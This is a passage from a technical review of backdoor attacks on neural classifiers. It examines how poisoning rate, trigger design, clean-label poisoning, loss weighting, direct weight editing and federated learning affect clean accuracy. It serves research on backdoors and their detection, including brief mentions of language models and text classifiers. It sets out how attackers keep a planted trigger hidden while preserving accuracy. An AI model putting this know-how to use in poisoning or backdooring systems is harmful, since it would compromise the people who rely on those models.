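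The results on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, have a similar problem. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 69.21% with BadNets and 69.24% with Blended, against a baseline of 72.33%. Wu and colleagues describe this as a slight drop, but they took the baseline from a public website instead of training it themselves. The three-point gap probably reflects a difference in training, because the two attacks gave almost the same clean accuracy even though their triggers were very different and their success rates were 76% and 99%.

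### Why a small white patch costs more than a cartoon

The 2.58-point loss for BadNets at 10% poisoning is harder to explain. Blended relabels just as many pictures and loses only 0.43 points, so the loss of 5,000 correctly labelled examples cannot account for the BadNets drop.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues varied the width of the white patch. The result for the three-pixel patch is identical to that of the 10% run above, so the tests of the other widths presumably used the same poisoning rate.

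| Width of the patch (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-accuracy drop (points) | 5.09 | 3.70 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 65 | 90 | 95 | 97 | 98 |

A larger patch lowers clean accuracy less and makes the backdoor more reliable. This may be because smaller triggers are more likely to occur in clean pictures. Many photographs have a white pixel in the corner, but fewer have a pure white square of 25 pixels there. A network that treats a white corner as the trigger will misclassify some clean photographs with pale backgrounds, while one that responds to fewer white corners will miss some triggers. Nobody in this study tested that explanation, but it fits the results of Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, where the corner is dark in every clean picture and even a single bright pixel caused no measurable drop in clean accuracy.

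VGG-19, an older and simpler design, shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy drops shrink from 5.6 points to 1.5. The evidence is mixed on the German road signs. PreAct-ResNet18 loses 2.5 points with the smallest patch and 0.6 with the largest, while VGG-19 shows no clear trend.

### The other networks

PreAct-ResNet18 is the most accurate of the five networks on CIFAR-10 and among the least affected by backdoors. At 10% poisoning, the four data-only attacks that change labels (BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA) lowered clean accuracy on VGG-19, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161 by at least one point in 11 of 12 cases, with a maximum drop of 2.6 points. LF lowered it by 0.7 points on PreAct-ResNet18, but by 2.4 on VGG-19 and 2.5 on DenseNet-161.

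Part of this again comes from the baselines. On VGG-19, the six data-only attacks at 0.1% poisoning average 90.83% clean accuracy, 0.55 points below the official baseline of 91.38%, although most of them barely produce a working backdoor. The VGG-19 drops are therefore probably about half a point too large. On DenseNet-161 the same gap is only 0.14 points, so the losses there are more convincing.

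Wu and colleagues downloaded a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, with weights already trained on ImageNet. Its baseline accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.56%. At 10% poisoning, it lost 0.09 points with Blended, 0.26 with SSBA and 1.98 with BadNets. The three attacks rank in the same order on PreAct-ResNet18.

Two other sets of results are too unstable to use. EfficientNet-B3's accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 53% to 75% across attacks and poisoning rates, with no sensible pattern. With WaNet, it beat its own baseline by 7 to 11 points at every poisoning rate, even though the backdoor barely worked. VGG-19, attacked with Input-aware at 10% poisoning, scored 77.69% in the main results, a drop of almost 14 points, but 88.48% in the separate test of the attack's settings, apparently with the same configuration. Each setting was run only once, so a reader can't tell which score is the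 anomaly.

### Comparison with the original papers

BadNets reduces clean accuracy more in the re-run than in the original paper. Gu and colleagues found no loss on digits and a loss of 0.7 points for the yellow square on American road signs, while BackdoorBench finds losses of 1.3 to 2.6 points at the two highest rates. Blended reduces accuracy less in the re-run, even with a stronger trigger. Chen and colleagues lost up to 2.24 points on faces when they blended in the cartoon at 2% strength, while BackdoorBench uses ten times that strength and never loses more than 0.43 points on this network. The tasks differ, so neither comparison is a strict replication.

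The benchmark is also not fully independent of the original claims. Wu and colleagues used a paper's recommended settings where it gave them. Otherwise, they searched for values that gave clean accuracy and attack success comparable to the published figures, then kept those values for other datasets and poisoning rates. Some agreement with the original papers therefore results from how the settings were chosen. They also left out attacks they found difficult to reproduce, and an attack that works only after delicate tuning might well reduce clean accuracy more when run by people other than its developers.

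These choices should make the drops look smaller, if anything. But the researchers did not tune each attack separately for every dataset and network, as a real attacker might, which could make the drops look larger. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

### The trade-off between success and accuracy

Comparing attacks at the same poisoning rate can also mislead. At 0.5%, BadNets lowers clean accuracy by 0.14 points and Blended by 0.22, a difference that is just noise. But the BadNets attack succeeds half the time, compared with 93% for Blended. To reach 89%, BadNets needs ten times as much poisoned data, and its accuracy drop rises to 1.26 points.

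For this reason, Pang and colleagues, who compared eight attacks in TrojanZoo, plot the success rate against the clean-accuracy drop over a range of settings and measure the area under the curve. The larger the area, the less clean accuracy an attack loses to reach a high success rate.

BackdoorBench does not report such an area, but its results at five poisoning rates trace part of the curve. On PreAct-ResNet18, Blended is clearly better for the attacker than BadNets with a 3 × 3 patch, but this comparison depends on the trigger size. With a 5 × 5 patch, BadNets reaches 98% success for a 0.66-point drop in clean accuracy, so a larger trigger shifts the whole curve. The larger patch is also harder to conceal, which neither axis measures.

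### Collections of clean and backdoored models

TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, built collections of clean and backdoored networks so that researchers could test their detection methods. One of the first contained 1,000 classifiers of artificial road signs, half of them backdoored, and all 1,000 were more than 99% accurate on clean pictures.

Clean accuracy differs by less than one point between any two networks in that collection, so it is a poor way to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The accuracy requirement guarantees this small difference, however much a backdoor normally lowers accuracy, because a network that had lost two points to its backdoor would not have qualified.

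## Experiments that vary the poisoning rate and the visibility of the trigger

In the BackdoorBench re-runs, the small white patch barely lowered clean-task accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but lowered it by about two and a half points at 10%. Experiments that change only the rate can show whether the loss grows gradually or appears suddenly. Experiments that vary the trigger's size, strength and position show how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

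### Dose curves for relabelled pictures

Gu and colleagues plotted the earliest curve of error against poisoning rate, for handwritten digits. As the poisoned share of the training set grew, the error on clean digits rose and the error on digits with the trigger fell. The backdoor already worked at 10%. They did not list the error rates, so the plot shows that clean accuracy fell but not exactly by how much. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of triggers in image classifiers, lists the poisoning rates that Gu and colleagues used as 10%, 30% and 50%.

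Abad and colleagues tested much lower poisoning rates and repeated their experiments far more often. They took four networks already trained on ImageNet, kept most layers fixed, and retrained the rest on a set of pictures in which up to 2% had a square patch and a false label. Poisoned pictures replaced clean ones, so the training set stayed the same size. They trained each configuration five times and used up to 45 combinations of patch size, position and colour. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their average accuracies, which appear to combine the results for all the patches.

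| Dataset | Network | Baseline (%) | 0.5% poison | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 98.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | GoogLeNet | 98.75 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | ResNet-152 | 98.83 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.09 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.17 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 92.54 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
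| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 96.88 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 93.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 21.73 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 70.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 83.96 | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 72.66 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Eleven of the twelve rows show an accuracy loss at every poisoning rate, and in most of them the loss grows with each increase in the rate. The exception, VGG-19 on MNIST, has an unreliable baseline. Its five clean runs have a spread of 1.17 points, so one of them probably went badly.

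Most of these losses are too small to detect by comparing a single pair of networks, but they increase steadily with the poisoning rate, which is hard to put down to chance. A user would hardly notice them, except perhaps the two points that ResNet-152 loses on Tiny ImageNet. Abad and colleagues conjecture from that case that accuracy falls more with strong networks and large datasets. The rest of the table gives little support for this. ResNet-152 is also the strongest network on CIFAR-10, where it loses only 0.32 points, and AlexNet, the weakest network on Tiny ImageNet, loses a larger share of its accuracy there than ResNet-152 does (3.9% against 2.5%).

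Simpler classifiers can also carry a backdoor at much higher poisoning rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisoned up to 20% of the training data for several classical methods. On MNIST, clean accuracy never changed by more than 1.15 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear support vector machine at the 20% rate. This method only adds up weighted pixel values, so the trigger can't change how much the other pixels count. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

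### Why more poison can lower clean accuracy

Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, chosen at random, and gives them all one target label. This changes the training set in three ways.

Poisoning leaves only 45,000 pictures untouched, so the network has fewer correct examples to learn from. It also unbalances the labels. The target label now appears on 9,500 pictures and each of the other nine on 4,500, so the network may favour the target class when it is unsure. If the network learns to recognise the trigger, though, the trigger accounts for the extra target labels, and the clean pictures are as balanced as before.

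Poisoning with a faint trigger also gives different labels to nearly identical pictures, such as a horse with the trigger and a clean horse. If the network cannot detect the trigger, poisoning a tenth of the horses amounts to mislabelling them. With unlimited data, the network's best prediction for a horse would still be "horse" until the poisoning rate passed one half. With limited data, it may memorise some of the wrong labels and repeat them on similar clean pictures.

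At a 10% poisoning rate in BackdoorBench, BadNets loses about two points more clean accuracy than Blended, probably because its trigger is a small, easily confused patch. The missing examples and the shift in labels can't explain the difference, since both attacks relabel the same number of images.

Wu and colleagues' measurements of learning speed fit this account. They tracked the loss on clean and poisoned pictures during training and found that networks usually learned the poisoned pictures first, and learned them faster when the trigger was stronger or the poisoning rate higher. With BadNets, the networks learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the small size of the patch. Until a network has learned the trigger, a poisoned picture acts like a mislabeled one, so a trigger that is learned slowly may do more harm to clean accuracy.

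Clean error can also rise without a shortage of correct examples. It did in the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, where the original images stayed in the training set.

At very high poisoning rates, the shortage of clean examples probably does lower clean accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tests a defence for training on poisoned data, reports that clean accuracy fell once the rate passed 30% for the WaNet attack and 40% for the Dynamic attack. At a rate of 50%, only 30% and 40% of the training examples remained benign, respectively. All these networks were trained with the defence, so it may have caused some of the loss.

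### Clean-label poisoning

Clean-label poisoning adds no false labels and doesn't change the class balance. But the altered images all come from the target class, so any shortage of clean examples affects only that class.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that simply adding a patch to correctly labelled pictures rarely produces a backdoor. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one target class. The network can already recognise a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the poisoned pictures to make them hard for a network to classify, though a person would still accept the labels. Training gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, and the easiest way to get these right is to rely on the patch.

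Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, left the pictures undistorted except for a faint signal spread over the whole image. For road signs, the signal was a horizontal wave of light and dark, the attack that BackdoorBench calls SIG. For digits, whose plain dark background makes a slight change easy for a network to detect, it was a gradual increase in brightness from one side to the other.

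The poisoning rate matters because the trigger should be sufficient for the network to choose the target class, but not necessary. If too few training images carry the trigger, the network does not learn to respond to it. If too many do, the network relies on the trigger instead of learning the class's own features, so it misclassifies clean images of that class.

The poisoning rates in these experiments stayed below the harmful level. With up to 40% of one digit's training images altered, clean accuracy stayed above 97%, compared with about 99% without an attack. With 20% of one road sign's images altered, accuracy was above 95% for every class, compared with an overall baseline of about 98%. The figures under attack are lower bounds, so they don't rule out a loss of one or two points.

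Poisoning rates are easy to misread because some papers report them as a share of the target class and others as a share of the whole training set. With ten equal classes, 40% of one class is 4% of the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* poisons 50% of the target class in its two clean-label attacks, because at 10% they succeeded 48% and 2% of the time.

### When the attacker alters every picture of a class

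In CIFAR-10, the target class has 5,000 training pictures, a tenth of the whole set. At a 5% poisoning rate, a clean-label attacker alters half of them. At 10%, the limit for such an attack, the attacker alters all of them, leaving no clean pictures of that class in the training set.

Wu and colleagues compared these two rates for Turner and colleagues' attack, which Wu and colleagues call LC. Before applying a defence, they measured the backdoored network's accuracy on a clean sample equal in size to 5% of the training data. It was 99% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher one. They conclude that a network fits clean pictures less well when the poisoning rate is high. That is true, but the missing class explains the drop more specifically, and this explanation can be checked against the test results.

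If the network failed on every clean picture of the target class and did as well as before on the others, it would lose about a tenth of its 93.9% accuracy, or 9.4 points. The measured drops on the test set are very close to this for two quite different triggers, at 9.31 points for LC and 9.42 for SIG. A general failure to fit clean data would give no reason to expect a drop of that size. Blended, which alters just as many pictures but across all classes, loses less than half a point.

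The 92% accuracy on the clean sample fits this explanation less closely. Losing the whole target class would have lowered accuracy from 99% to about 89%, so the network apparently still recognised perhaps a quarter of the images in that class, possibly because it had seen altered versions of the same pictures in training. A table of accuracy by class would show whether all of the loss falls on the target class.

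Turner and colleagues, however, altered between 0.4% and 100% of the target class and reported no apparent effect on test accuracy, which was about 92% with augmentation and 87% without. A nine-point fall would have been obvious. Augmentation can crop the patch out of some pictures, which gives the network clean views of the class, but that can't explain the result without augmentation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 86.94% at a 5% poisoning rate and 87.02% at 10% for undistorted clean-label poisoning of CIFAR-10. The results table does not give the denominator for these rates. If they are shares of the target class, at least 90% of the class was still clean and no fall would be expected. If they are shares of the whole set, the result contradicts BackdoorBench.

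At lower poisoning rates, the evidence is more consistent. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and measured accuracy on the target class separately. Accuracy on that class was 91 to 93%, similar to the overall accuracy of 91 or 92%, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

The size of the target class may explain why clean-label poisoning does little harm to clean accuracy in text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) raised the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10% on three datasets, and clean accuracy stayed around 90%. Two of the datasets, IMDB and SST2, contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, so each class holds about half the examples. If the rates refer to the whole training set, even a 10% rate leaves about four fifths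 of the target class clean. On a hate-speech dataset, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to 60%, with most of the gain below a poisoning rate of 5%. On IMDB, a rate of 1 or 2% was enough for almost complete success.

### Fainter triggers need more poison

An attacker wants a trigger that people don't notice, few poisoned examples and a high success rate. The experiments show that improving one of these usually makes another worse. Learning theory gives a formula for the trade-off between trigger strength and poisoning rate.

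In the study by Abad and colleagues, the trigger's size mattered more than the poisoning rate. The triggers were square patches whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. With a black patch in the bottom right corner and a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to over 90%. Once the patch was large, raising the poisoning rate made little difference.

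How visible a trigger is also depends on the images. A black patch in the corner of a handwritten digit disappears into the background, and the backdoor mostly fails. A small patch in the middle gets mixed up with the digit or object, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 most networks then had success rates of only about 10%. The pattern reversed on Tiny ImageNet, where patches in the middle worked and those in the corners mostly failed, perhaps because its objects are not centred. Colour sometimes had a large effect. With the smallest patch and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, changing the patch from black to white (and moving it to another corner) raised GoogLeNet's success rate from 10% to almost 90%.

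The two nearly invisible triggers tested, SSBA and WaNet, needed a higher poisoning rate than the patch. At a 2% rate, the patch reached 99% success, SSBA 90% and WaNet 59%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. Clean accuracy did not fall substantially with either, but at these rates WaNet would not give an attacker a reliable backdoor.

A fainter trigger need not lower clean accuracy much at a fixed poisoning rate, but the attacker has to raise the rate to make it work, and the loss grows with the rate. In BackdoorBench, Blended reaches 95% attack success at a 1% rate and lowers clean accuracy by 0.14 points, while the fainter SSBA requires a 5% rate and lowers it by 0.63. A trigger can also lower accuracy directly if poisoned pictures are hard for the network to distinguish from clean ones. For example, in the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, the largest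 loss occurred at a blending strength of only 2%. Attackers who control the training can reduce both kinds of loss by learning an invisible trigger together with the network.

An attacker can also use a stronger trigger at test time than the one in the training data. Barni and colleagues trained networks on digits with a signal of strength 30 and then tested them with stronger versions. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the four target digits for which they list results.

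| Share of target class altered | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 | 55 | 64 | 70 |
| 30% | 65 | 74 | 85 | 90 |
| 40% | 79 | 85 | 92 | 95 |

Moving down the table requires more poison and may lower clean accuracy, while moving right has neither effect because it changes only the trigger strength used in the test, after training has finished. A paper that reports a success rate therefore needs to give the trigger strengths used in both training and the test.

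### The rate at which a loss becomes measurable

A single result gives the accuracy loss at only one poisoning rate, and the rates ranged from 0.5% to 50% in the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed. A paper that reports no loss at 1% and one that reports a three-point loss at 20% may be consistent with the same curve of accuracy loss against poisoning rate.

With a whole curve and repeated runs, we can estimate where the loss first stands out from noise. For five baseline runs with standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error on their average is

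margin = 2.78 × s/√5

If the spreads that Abad and colleagues report are standard deviations, s is 0.145 points for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and the margin is 0.18 points. The 0.20-point loss at a 0.5% poisoning rate just exceeds that margin. By the same test, the loss becomes measurable at 1% for GoogLeNet and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it becomes measurable at 0.5% for ResNet-152 and only at 2% for the other three networks. These thresholds account for variation between training runs on one test set, and a different test set might shift them a little.

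BackdoorBench gives much higher thresholds for the same kind of attack because it has only one run per setting. If we allow for its slightly high baseline, the loss becomes measurable at a 5% poisoning rate for BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18 and at 10% for SSBA, but never for Blended. The threshold therefore depends on the precision of the experiment as well as on the attack, and a paper that finds no loss at 1% may have had too few runs to detect one.

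Clean performance sometimes barely changes as the poisoning rate rises, then drops abruptly. *Parasite* (2025) put backdoors into diffusion models, which generate pictures, and measured quality by how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones. Quality hardly changed at a 5% poisoning rate and remained almost as good until the rate reached 45%, when quality fell sharply and the model sometimes failed to produce a picture at all.

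In BackdoorBench's clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, clean-task accuracy drops abruptly somewhere between poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The benchmark has no rates in between, so it can't show whether a network needs a few dozen or a few thousand clean pictures of the target class to keep its accuracy.

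## Attacks that train the model to keep its clean accuracy

Attackers who control training can make clean accuracy an explicit goal and keep training until the network reaches it. If accuracy losses were small only when attackers did this, the small losses would reflect the attacker's effort more than any property of networks. The most useful experiments here therefore weaken or remove the part of the training objective that protects clean accuracy.

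### The weighted objective

Let L_clean be a network's average loss on clean examples with correct labels, and L_backdoor its average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's labels. The attacker minimises

L = α L_clean + β L_backdoor

Pang and colleagues use an objective of this form in TrojanZoo, with α = λ and β = 1. Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies.

At a minimum of the weighted loss αL_clean + βL_backdoor, the weighted gradients cancel, so α∇L_clean = −β∇L_backdoor. If the attacker then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the backdoor loss by a small amount δ, the clean loss rises by about (β/α)δ. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it rises by about a quarter of δ. Raising α protects clean accuracy but makes the backdoor less reliable. If the network can bring both losses close to zero at once, however, any positive α and β should give about the same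 accuracy. How much clean accuracy changes with α and β therefore roughly measures how much the two tasks conflict.

Data poisoning has the same form. If the attacker poisons a share ρ of the training examples, the victim's average training loss is

(1 − ρ) L_clean + ρ L_backdoor

At a 1% poisoning rate, clean examples carry 99% of the weight in the training loss, so the victim's own training preserves clean accuracy. An attacker who controls training can choose how heavily to weight clean and poisoned examples regardless of how many there are of each, change that weighting during training, and design the trigger at the same time.

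### Balancing the two gradients

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) treats the backdoor as a second task for the same network. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss but never sees the training data or the finished network, so they cannot try several weightings of the two tasks' losses and keep the best. Instead, the code recalculates the loss weights during training with the multiple gradient descent algorithm, a general method for training one network on several tasks.

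Suppose there are two tasks, with gradients g_c for the clean loss and g_b for the backdoor loss. The algorithm chooses the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖α g_c + (1 − α) g_b‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = g_b · (g_b − g_c) / ‖g_c − g_b‖²

If this value lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Otherwise, a small step along the combined gradient lowers both losses by the same amount, unless the combined gradient is zero, in which case no small step improves both. The task with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight. For example, if the gradients are at right angles and the clean one is three times as long, α is 0.1. This keeps either task from dominating the other, but only on the current training examples, so it doesn't guarantee test accuracy.

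Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared balanced and fixed loss weights on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The network's main task was to read the two-digit number. One trigger made it output the sum of the digits and another made it output their product, so training combined three losses.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, sum (%) | Success, product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 9.59 | 0.99 |
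| Fixed weights, one third each | 94.48 | 93.13 | 94.03 |
| Balanced weights | 96.04 | 95.17 | 95.47 |

Fixed weights lowered clean accuracy by 1.28 points, while the balanced network scored 0.28 points above the baseline. If the test set has 10,000 pictures, as MNIST's does, only the loss exceeds sampling noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that balancing improves clean accuracy by at least 3%, but the accuracies they report differ by only 1.56 points. The 1.28-point loss comes from the only fixed setting they list, which was not tuned and gives the clean task a third of the weight. An attacker able to try several settings might find a better one.

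With balanced weights, the losses on other tasks were small too. Training on ImageNet from scratch with a nine-pixel trigger left accuracy at 65.3%. When the researchers added backdoors to an already trained ImageNet network with 69.1% accuracy, the same trigger caused no loss, a single-pixel trigger lowered accuracy to 68.9%, and a toy placed in the scene lowered it to 68.7%. These losses are measured against the network before any further training, so the extra training itself may account for some of them. A backdoor that made a face-counting network identify four particular people lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 86.9%, a difference of about ten of the 2,444 test photographs.

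If the trigger often occurs in ordinary inputs, no choice of weights can prevent a loss of accuracy. In one experiment, the trigger was the name of the film director Ed Wood. The network classified any review containing it as positive, so every negative review that mentioned him became an error on an ordinary test. Few reviews mention him, so accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. If 5% of inputs contained a trigger and half of those had a label other than the target, a perfectly reliable backdoor could lower accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

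### Triggers designed during training

An attacker can also adapt the trigger to the network. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trains a second network, a generator, to produce triggers. The classifier minimises the unweighted sum of the clean and backdoor losses, while the generator minimises only the backdoor loss.

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained the generator to produce a different trigger for each picture, meant to work only on that picture. During training, 80% of examples stay clean, 10% carry their own trigger and the target label, and 10% carry another picture's trigger and keep their correct label. These shares act as weights in the objective, which also includes a diversity loss that penalises the generator for giving similar triggers to different pictures.

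The same researchers then developed *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the image-warping attack in BackdoorBench. They fix the warp before training and train only the classifier. They leave 70% of examples clean, apply the fixed warp and the target label to 10%, and apply other warps with correct labels to the remaining 20%.

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) trains the classifier and a generator of invisible triggers together, weighting the clean and backdoor losses equally. It then freezes the generator and continues training the classifier alone.

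All three attacks use a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Baseline given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 94.65 | 99.32 | None |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.49 | 93.16 | None |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 94.15 | 99.55 | None |
| WaNet, average of eight networks | 94.42 | 99.40 | None |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 94.43 | 93.36 | None |
| LIRA, all-to-one | 94 | 100 | 94 |
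| LIRA, all-to-all | 94 | 94 | 94 |

In both of their papers, Nguyen and Tran state that their backdoored networks classify clean pictures as well as ordinary networks do, but neither paper gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor. Baselines from other sources don't show whether the backdoor lowered accuracy, because the all-to-one Input-aware network is 0.72 points less accurate than the TrojanZoo baseline and a full point more accurate than the BackdoorBench one.

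The baseline for LIRA is a clean accuracy listed in a table of training settings in Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*. This figure appears to be for the network without a backdoor. The measured drop is zero, but both accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so the true difference could be almost one percentage point in either direction.

The eight WaNet networks, each trained with a different warp, varied in clean accuracy by only 0.08 points. If that figure is a standard deviation, comparing them with eight clean networks that varied equally little could have detected a drop of about 0.1 points.

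The original training recipes also suggest that BackdoorBench's larger accuracy losses for these two attacks came from unfinished training. BackdoorBench stopped after 100 passes through the data. Nguyen and Tran only began reducing the classifier's step size at that point, and they continued to about 600 passes for the Input-aware attack. Their experiments also used data augmentation, which raises accuracy with or without a backdoor.

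Learning the trigger and classifier together can slow progress on the main task. After LIRA's first stage, which trains both, Doan and colleagues found that clean accuracy was lower than an ordinary classifier's on every dataset except handwritten digits. They argue that each change to the trigger generator produces harder poisoned examples, which shift the classifier's decision boundaries and may lower its accuracy on clean images. Further training with a fixed generator closed the gap. They do not give the size of the shortfall, and much of it may have been unfinished training, because the first stage lasted only 50 passes and an ordinary classifier on these datasets needs several hundred.

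The largest fall in clean accuracy came from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss from the Input-aware attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. The generator had started giving every picture the same trigger, so the classifier received pictures with that trigger under both the target label and their correct labels. But the loss still included the clean-accuracy term, and 80% of the examples were clean and correctly labelled. Contradictory labels on the other 20% don't force a classifier to fail on clean pictures, so the collapse was probably a failure of this training procedure. When Nguyen and Tran also removed the examples with mismatched triggers, the network trained normally and behaved like one with a BadNets backdoor.

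### Editing the weights directly

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add a backdoor to a trained network without further training. They look for neurons that barely affect accuracy on clean inputs and strengthen their response to the trigger until it changes the output. Other researchers have pursued the same aim by editing the weights of language models or replacing a whole subnetwork.

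Before changing a neuron, Hong and colleagues switch it off and measure clean accuracy on about 100 examples. They change it only if accuracy falls by no more than a set limit, which can be zero. This check can miss small losses, which can add up across several neurons. If switching off a neuron lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, all 100 answers would still be unchanged about three times in four.

They compared editing with ordinary data poisoning at rates of 5 to 20%, using up to four triggers per network. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

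| Network and data | Original accuracy (%) | After poisoning (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97 | 97 | 94 to 95 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 81 | 74 to 83 | 80 to 81 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 89 | 89 | 86 to 88 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | 98 | 98 | 99 |

The poisoned network was more accurate than the edited one in seven of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in two. Poisoning lowered accuracy by at most one point, except for a seven-point loss on SVHN, while editing lowered it by up to three points. Editing therefore did not preserve clean accuracy better than poisoning, even though it included a deliberate check on clean accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, so it can repair damage that a neuron-by-neuron check misses.

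Hong and colleagues report that further training often restored an edited network's original accuracy. But they describe training on the test data, which would by itself raise accuracy on those pictures.

### One participant among many

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it on local data, and the server averages their changes. An attacker who controls one participant can train that participant's copy in any way, but has only a small part of the clean data to use in preserving the shared model's accuracy.

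Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, wanted the shared model to be accurate on both its main task and the backdoor. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants and chose triggers that already occurred in some of its pictures, such as green cars, which the model should call birds. The attacker had 640 clean pictures and trained on batches of 44 clean and 20 backdoor pictures. After a single round of the attack, the backdoor worked almost every time. The researchers report no effect on main-task accuracy but give no figure for it. Only 30 pictures in the dataset show green cars, so even if the model misclassified all of them, overall accuracy would barely change.

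The attacker needed far more clean data for a pixel-pattern trigger, which can appear on any picture. Only five pictures in each batch of 64 had the trigger, yet the attack required 20,000 clean pictures, equal to 40% of CIFAR-10's training set. With much less clean data, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model overfitted and called most inputs birds. They don't report its clean accuracy, but if it called more than half of the clean pictures birds, its accuracy must be below 60%, because only a tenth of the pictures are birds.

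The objective still included the clean loss and gave it most of the weight, but that loss was computed on too few pictures. More recent attackers also make sure to include enough clean data. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), malicious participants minimise a combined loss on clean and triggered pictures and use an additional set of clean examples to stabilise accuracy.

### What happens without the clean-accuracy term

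If the attacker sets α to zero and trains only on triggered pictures, a network with an all-to-one backdoor can minimise the loss by giving every picture the target label, with or without the trigger. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then be 10%. A network with an all-to-all backdoor would probably give clean pictures the wrong class too, and its clean accuracy could approach zero. Both outcomes are inferred from the objective rather than measured, but the federated model that classified most inputs as birds showed a milder form of the first.

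BackdoorBench's clean-label attacks at a 10% poisoning rate were, in effect, an accidental version of this experiment for one class. They left no clean training images of the target class, which removed the clean-accuracy term for that class alone. Overall accuracy fell by more than nine points, though Turner and colleagues saw no such fall.

Reducing the weight has much less effect than removing the term. Doan and colleagues varied α from about 0.2 to 0.8, with β = 1 − α, and found that clean accuracy stayed close to its best value throughout. A larger α made the network learn the main task sooner but did not raise its final accuracy. Their plot covers accuracies from 95% to 100%, so it presumably shows results for handwritten digits or road signs, on which their networks reach 99%. Accuracy on a harder task might be more sensitive to the weights.

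Plain data poisoning often lowers clean accuracy as little as attacks that optimise to preserve it. This was true in the comparison by Hong and colleagues and for most of BackdoorBench's data-only attacks at low poisoning rates. The victim's many clean examples were enough to protect the main task.

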